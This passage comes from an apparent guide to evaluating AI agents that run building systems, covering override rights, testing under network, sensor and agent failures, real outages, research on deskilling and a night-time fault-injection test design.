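Xcel's defence was that customers had chosen to join. Emmett Romine, a vice president, said that they were paid to give up some control, and that brief discomfort helped keep the power supply reliable for everyone. This is a serious argument, because the utility most needs the reduction when a power station suddenly fails, and it may get very little if everyone can opt out on a hot afternoon. Staff of South Dakota's utility regulator had asked about opting out, and Xcel Energy replied in *Data Request No. 2-5*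 (2019) that all customers could opt out of ordinary events, but not of mandatory ones required by the regional grid operator.

People can join a programme without understanding when it removes the override. Xcel Energy's *Data Request No. 1-22* (2019) gave the regulator the company's Minnesota terms as an example. Those terms let customers opt out of "most" events and warned that customers who opted out too often could be removed from the programme. A customer could easily miss the significance of "most". CPR News (2022) reports that Xcel had adjusted thermostats in Colorado 35 times in six years and had let people override the change every time. The programme's public website mentioned the hottest summer days but not equipment failures. Talarico said he had no idea that he could be locked out.

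Some people didn't know which programme they were in, or said they had never joined one. Denver7 also interviewed Lisa Bledsoe, who paid $99 for a service call because she thought her air conditioner had broken. Xcel told her that she wasn't in AC Rewards, but that a decade earlier she had joined an older scheme that let the company cycle her air conditioner. Whether or not Xcel had caused her house to warm up that afternoon, she looked for a fault in the equipment because she didn't realise the company could control it.

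In terms of the seven steps, most of the locked-out customers knew about the override and could find and reach it, but had lost the authority to use it. The thermostat would have passed a usability test on an ordinary day, so an evaluator should also test controls under the rules for exceptional days. A few weeks after tenants sign up to such a scheme, the evaluator can ask them, "When would you be unable to change your thermostat?" If most answer "never", their signing up is weak evidence that they consented to being locked out.

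Utilities can also run these programmes without a lock. Google's terms for a similar scheme let customers override the change by turning the thermostat, and Xcel Energy now promises on an enrolment page that people can opt out of "any event, any time". Allowing overrides makes the reduction in demand less dependable. An owner who needs a lock could limit how warm a home may get, show when the lock will end, and exempt people for whom heat is dangerous.

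### Who should not have an override

One person's override can harm somebody else. An office worker who switches off a noisy fan may cut the fresh air to the whole floor, and a remote contractor who starts it again may injure the engineer working on it. In 1993, Bordass and colleagues reported complaints from people affected by the actions of others outside their working group, and warned that too much individual control could create conflicts nobody can resolve.

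York University dealt with this by giving people less control over temperature in larger rooms. People in single offices and living quarters could set their thermostats anywhere between a low and a high limit. In seminar rooms and libraries, they could choose only between two preset temperatures. Lecture rooms and dining halls were centrally controlled, with push-buttons in some areas.

Taking away all of people's control can backfire. Bordass and colleagues point out that people with a tamper-proof thermostat open the window when they are hot, which causes the thermostat to increase the heating. Some people who are cold break into the thermostat and turn it up.

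For the tower, it helps to define rights by the direction of the change as well as by the equipment:

| Person | May override | May not override |
|---|---|---|
| Office worker | The temperature of their own room, by two degrees for two hours | Ventilation for the floor |
| Clinic nurse | The agent's request for recirculated air, by keeping fresh air on | Smoke control |
| Night guard | The agent's changes to the clinic's air and to doors, by restoring the previous state | Frost protection; smoke control |
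| Remote contractor | Settings on the equipment named in the work order | Anything that somebody on site has isolated for repair |
| Engineer | Comfort settings and plant; the agent itself | A command from the firefighters' panel |

Keeping the fresh air on protects patients on most evenings, but it draws in smoke if there is a fire outside. Smoke control therefore has to take priority over the nurse's right to keep the air on, and the screen should show the nurse when it does.

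A software override is not enough to protect someone repairing a fan. American workplace safety rules require workers to isolate the equipment from its energy source and lock it out. Push buttons and selector switches don't count as isolation, so neither slot 8 nor the hand-off-auto switch is sufficient. The engineer needs to put a lock on the electrical disconnect, because neither the agent nor the contractor can remove that lock remotely.

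The evaluator should have participants attempt some overrides that the system should accept and some that it should reject, then count how many it wrongly rejects and wrongly accepts. Each rejection message should include who can make the change and how to reach them, so that a guard who isn't authorized to restart a stopped clinic fan knows whom to call.

Sometimes the person authorized to override the agent won't answer the phone. For those cases, the owner can give the guard an emergency right to start the clinic's fan, provided the system records the reason and immediately alerts the engineer and the facility manager. If guards use this right every week, the ordinary permissions are probably too narrow.

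## What happens when the building, the network or the agent is failing?

The guard's right to start the clinic's fan in an emergency doesn't help if the screen with the button has lost its network connection. The evaluator therefore has to repeat the important tests in degraded conditions, with part of the building, its network, its staff or the agent missing or faulty.

### Seven conditions to test

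| Condition | Example in the invented tower | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Lost network or cloud service | The agent runs on the vendor's servers, and the connection fails at 1 a.m. | Realise that nothing is ranking the alarms, and work from the plain list |
| Power cut | The generator restarts some fans but not others | Find out what is running and restart the rest in a safe order |
| Faulty sensor | The clinic's temperature reading sticks at 21 °C | Doubt a normal-looking number and check it another way |
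| Smoke and darkness | The guard can't read the panel or see the stairs | Follow the fire plan without a screen |
| Absent staff | The engineer is ill and the facility manager is on a flight | Find somebody else who is allowed to decide |
| Agent stopped | An update fails and the agent shuts down | Notice the silence and run the plant by hand |
| Agent still running but wrong | The agent asks for recirculated air because it works from an old timetable | Notice the mistake without an alarm or error message |

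The last condition, an agent that is wrong, is the hardest to notice. The agent keeps sending fluent messages at the usual times, and the guard may have nothing else to check them against. In most of the other conditions, something visibly stops working, such as a screen, a light or a colleague's phone. A stuck sensor is less obvious, but a second thermometer can reveal it.

Learned models can fail when people start using a building differently. *Intelligent Building Automation and Energy Optimization* (2026), a preprint without peer review, explains that developers often test a model on data from the same period as its training data. A model that scores well on such a test can remain "confidently incorrect" after hybrid work changes who comes in, a sensor drifts or a fan wears out, because it receives no signal that the old patterns no longer apply.

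Suppose the agent uses carbon dioxide levels to estimate how many people are in the clinic. In June, the engineer increases the fresh air supply, so the same number of patients now produces a lower reading. The agent reports a 95% probability that the clinic is empty while eight people are waiting for vaccinations. The sensor is accurate and the software hasn't crashed, so neither raises an alarm.

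The preprint recommends that such systems watch for these changes and, when they find one, fall back to something simpler, such as a fixed schedule with a minimum supply of fresh air. An evaluator can test this in a digital twin by adding evening sessions to the simulated clinic. The main measures are how long the agent takes to detect a change, how often it misses one and how often it reports one that didn't happen. False reports matter because staff may switch off an agent that keeps falling back for no reason. Each zone needs its own check, since a building-wide average can hide a problem in one clinic. The preprint uses illustrative cases and reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how well this works in a real building.

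To pass the test, the guard has to detect the change, understand a message such as "Clinic occupancy uncertain. Fresh air stays on", and know whether it requires any action.

### Three failures without an AI agent

An AI agent caused none of the following failures, but agents will depend on the same kinds of doors, networks and controllers.

In February 2026, electronic key fobs stopped opening the doors at an apartment complex in New York's Hudson Valley during severe cold. Hudson Valley Post, a local news site, reports at least five lockouts in less than a week, based on residents' accounts. There were no mechanical keys, so residents had to wait for managers to reset the fobs from office computers. One resident waited nearly an hour for a response at around 5 a.m., when it was about 5 °F (−15 °C). The cause is unconfirmed. The site suggests that the cold weakened the fobs' batteries or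 the door readers, but resetting a fob from a computer wouldn't recharge a weak battery.

Facebook's staff had more options in October 2021, but the failure disabled most of them. The company's services went down late in the morning, US Eastern time, and returned that evening, according to Communications of the ACM. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that a command issued during routine maintenance had disconnected all its data centres. A program that should have blocked the command had a bug. A safety feature then made the outage worse by withdrawing the servers that direct the rest of the internet to Facebook, as it does whenever they lose contact with the data centres.

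Engineers couldn't repair the network remotely because the normal and backup connections were both down, and many of their diagnostic tools relied on the servers that had withdrawn. They had to travel to Facebook's data centres, which were designed to be hard to enter and whose equipment is hard to modify even from inside. Krebs on Security (2021) cites a source who said that most of the employees unable to reverse the change were working remotely. Fox Business' *Facebook employees' badges not allowing them in buildings amid outage* adds, citing the New York Times, that some badges didn't open the doors. The company's account doesn't mention badges, and SFist (2021) noted that people claiming online to be employees said theirs worked. SFist also quoted an anonymous poster who said that the people with physical access to the equipment didn't know how to log in to it. The tower could have the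 same problem if the guard is at the controller and the contractor with the password is at home.

In the third case, attackers locked a German engineering firm out of the building automation system it had built for an office client. Dark Reading's *Lights Out* (2021) reports that the attackers wiped three-quarters of the devices, including light switches and shutter controllers, and set a password on them. Staff switched the lights on and off at the circuit breakers and ran other services by hand for several weeks. The manufacturers couldn't recover the password, but security researchers eventually found it in a device's memory, and the firm had the system working again within 30 minutes. Nobody knows who the attackers were, partly because the system kept no logs. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, later confirmed that an attacker could wipe and lock devices of this type if the devices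 lacked additional security settings.

In each case, people's options depended on whether they had something that didn't share the fault. The German staff had circuit breakers, while the Hudson Valley residents had nothing. An evaluator can therefore ask how somebody would do each critical task without the network, the usual login or the agent. If the answer is to phone the supplier, the evaluator should test it by calling at 3 a.m. Cripps' *When Buildings Go Offline* (2026), a law firm's article, warns that a supplier's outage can keep tenants out of an office, and that responsibility for a failed building system may be split between the landlord, a managing agent and a technology provider. The guard needs to know which of them will respond when a system fails.

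Facebook considers tighter everyday security worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. That may be right for a data centre, but it is harder to defend for the front door of a block of flats in winter.

### Can people still take over?

As Bainbridge argued, people with a working switch may no longer know how to use it well. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. More automation generally improved performance and reduced workload when the automation worked, but made performance worse when it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

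Only nine of the 18 experiments measured how people performed after the automation failed, and most of the 18 used students. Performance seemed to drop most when the automation chose the action as well as analysing information. If that holds in buildings, an engineer who gets a diagnosis from the agent and then picks the remedy will be better prepared for a failure than one who only watches the agent change setpoints.

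This trade-off may not hold for professionals in complex workplaces. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning tested licensed crews in a full nuclear control-room simulator. More automation didn't make the crews worse at handling failures, and their situation awareness improved. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested a different kind of failure, in which a valve in the plant failed to close but the system that helped the crews with their procedures kept working. They also noted that with eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real loss in performance. They concluded that the question remains open for complex real work. An evaluator should therefore test failures of the agent as well as of the building's equipment, because a guard who copes with a broken fan while the agent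 is helping may not cope without the agent.

Evidence that skills fade over months is also disputed. Most of it comes from colonoscopy, where software points out possible growths to the doctor. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. In procedures without the software, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the software was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists published objections that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that the number of adenomas found per procedure didn't fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill.

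A newer trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no loss. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 procedures before, during and after use of the software. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before they used it and 27.2% after it was removed. The result doesn't rule out a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish loss.

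Outside medicine, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked a simulated assistant for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone. They chose when to ask, so this may partly be because weaker solvers asked more. Weinschenk (2026), in *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands*, writes about data-centre staff, whose work is closer to a building engineer's. She found little direct research, but managers described people who concentrated so hard on scanning QR codes that they overlooked visible leaks of fuel and coolant. She recommends regular manual drills for everyone. Her employer, the Uptime Institute, sells training and may benefit from this advice, but the advice is sensible and cheap to follow.

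To find out whether the tower's engineers are losing skill, an owner needs a comparison group. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes comparing people's unassisted decisions after a period of assistance with the decisions they would have made if they had never been assisted. In practice, engineers from similar buildings without an agent can do the same exercises as the tower's engineers, at the start and at the six-month follow-up.

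### A fault-injection test at night

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see how the system and the people respond. In this example, the evaluator tests whether one guard can cope when the cloud connection fails, a temperature sensor in the clinic's medicine store sticks and a deaf resident needs help. The test runs on a simulator, and a deaf participant plays the resident.

1. **Set the limits.** The clinic says the medicines must stay below 25 °C. The engineer estimates that the store, normally at 21 °C, would take 100 minutes to get that warm without cooling. The evaluator decides that a resident may wait outside for ten minutes at most.
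2. **Rehearse the faults.** With no participant present, the evaluator checks that each fault has the intended effect and can be removed, then saves a list of every setpoint and command in force.
3. **Start quietly, at midnight.** The guard works for an hour with the agent running normally.
4. **Freeze the sensor at 1:00.** It keeps reading 21 °C, which is also the setpoint, so the controller stops cooling and the store warms up. The agent uses the same sensor and lists the clinic as normal.
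5. **Cut the cloud connection at 1:30.** The agent's ranked list stays on the screen but stops updating. The local controllers and the plain alarm list still work.
6. **Bring the resident to the side door at 1:40.** The key on the resident's phone needs the cloud, and the intercom only carries voices. The participant stands at a copy of the door panel in a heated room.
7. **Provide a clue at 1:50.** A second sensor in the store reaches 23 °C and raises a minor alarm on the plain list.
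8. **Give no hints.** If the guard phones the engineer at home, a colleague playing the engineer takes five minutes to answer and knows only what the guard says.
9. **Reconnect the agent at 2:20.** It still reads 21 °C and may send commands that have been waiting since 1:30. The evaluator records whether it undoes anything the guard has done.
10. **Finish at 3:00.** The store would have reached 25 °C at 2:40 without help. The guard writes a handover message for the day engineer, and the evaluator explains the faults.

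For the first half hour after the sensor sticks, the agent is running but has the wrong reading. It then becomes unavailable, and returns with the same wrong reading. A guard who has found the fault by 2:20 has to decide whether to rely on the agent or the second sensor.

This run can't show which fault caused the trouble, so testers should also try each fault separately, with different guards. If 13 of 15 guards find the stuck sensor when it is the only fault, but only 6 of another 15 find it during the full scenario, the combination of faults probably explains the difference. If the combination made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 2% of the time.

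### Measuring the recovery

| Measure | How to score it | Example of a poor result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the first visible sign of each fault to the guard's first response to it | The guard works from the frozen list for 40 minutes |
| Correct diagnosis | Whether the guard identifies the stuck sensor and the lost connection | "The clinic is warm because the agent is off" |
| Time to a safe state | Until the medicines are safe and the resident is indoors | The resident gets in after 35 minutes |
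| Quality of the handover message | Whether an engineer who reads only the message can say what is broken, what the guard did and what is still under manual control | "Some trouble in the clinic, all fine now" |
| Harm to occupants | Minutes above 25 °C; minutes the resident waited; whether the resident knew help was coming | The guard speaks into the intercom and assumes the resident heard |
| Return to normal | Differences between the commands now in force and the list saved beforehand | A temporary setpoint is still in force at breakfast |

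Diagnosis and safety need separate scores. A guard who moves the medicines to a cool room has made them safe without knowing what is wrong. Another might lower the setpoint to 18 °C, which restarts the cooling. But the stuck sensor will never read 18 °C, so the cooling won't stop, and by morning the store may be too cold. This guard would pass a test that ended as soon as the temperature began to fall.

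Restoring service can cause new faults. When Facebook's network came back, its engineers restored services gradually, because a sudden surge in traffic and power demand could have caused more crashes. After a power cut, the tower's engineer may likewise need to restart ten air-handling units one at a time. The cut may also have cleared overrides that were still needed.

The evaluator therefore checks every command against the saved list, including those the agent sent after it reconnected. Some differences are intentional, such as a fan that must stay on until somebody replaces the sensor. Any other difference is a stray command, which somebody must remove before the test ends.

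### What to test live

Facebook's "storm" drills show that live fault injection is possible. Its engineers take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline to test whether the remaining systems keep working. But the tower has only one clinic, so it has no equivalent of the other regions to which Facebook can move its traffic.

A live test suits faults that do little harm and are easy to reverse. The engineer can disconnect the agent from two office floors on a weekday afternoon, or stop it altogether while standing beside the plant. Staff can also try the backup way of opening each door, as long as there is someone with a key on each side. These tests can reveal, for example, that a door needs the cloud, contrary to the drawings.

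Tests that involve the clinic's air, several faults at once or a guard alone at night belong on the simulator. So do tests of an agent that is confidently wrong, because the evaluator would otherwise have to let it make real mistakes. For smoke and darkness, participants can wear goggles that blur their sight and practise at an unlit copy of the control desk, since artificial smoke in the real corridor could set off the detectors.

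Fire alarms, smoke control, emergency lighting and the emergency release of doors must keep working throughout. Five precautions help:

- The test equipment has no connection that could send commands to these systems. A setting that merely tells it not to is too weak, since Facebook also had a program meant to block dangerous commands.
- A second person watches the real fire panel and does nothing else.
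- Any real alarm ends the test at once, and everyone knows the phrase that announces this.
- The simulator's alarms play only through the participant's headset or screen, so nobody elsewhere in the building mistakes them for real ones.
- Someone qualified checks the fire systems before and after the test.

The owner also needs to confirm that these systems are independent of the agent, in a separate live test run by the firm that maintains the fire alarm. With the agent, the cloud connection and the building automation server off, the firm sets off a detector and checks that the alarm sounds, the doors release and the smoke fans start. If a smoke fan needs the server, the owner should fix that before testing anything else.

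### Too many combinations

The seven conditions give 127 possible combinations, and more once you count which sensor fails or who is on duty. Nobody can test them all, but an evaluator can rank them by how often they are likely to occur and how much harm they could do. The figures below are invented, with harm scored as 1 for a nuisance, 10 for spoiled stock, 100 for an injury and 1,000 for a death.

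| Combination | Times a year | Harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent wrongly believes the clinic is empty; guard alone | 4 | 100 | 400 |
| Power cut; doors won't open from outside; severe cold | 0.2 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Cloud connection lost; stuck clinic sensor; guard alone; resident locked out | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| Agent stopped; engineer runs the offices by hand | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Smoke; power cut; network down | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 |

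The score alone isn't enough to decide what to test. A fire during a power cut, in the last row, scores lowest because it is so rare, yet no owner should skip that test. A sensible rule is to test every combination that could kill someone, unless an engineer can show that it can't occur, and to use the score to choose among the rest.

Failures can share causes, which makes it easy to underestimate how often they coincide. Suppose the cloud connection fails on ten nights a year and the engineer can't reach the building on twenty. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide about once every two years (10 × 20 ÷ 365 = 0.55 nights a year). But if four of the ten connection failures happen in storms that also block the roads, they coincide on at least four nights a year. The evaluator should start from causes, such as a storm, a cold snap or a bad software update, and list everything each would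 affect. The Hudson Valley residents had to deal with cold, failed fobs and a closed office on the same nights.

The ranking will still miss some combinations. Facebook had long run drills, but had never simulated the loss of the network connecting all its data centres. An owner can allow for this by drawing one combination at random from the bottom of the list each year and adding every real failure to the list, including those in other people's buildings.
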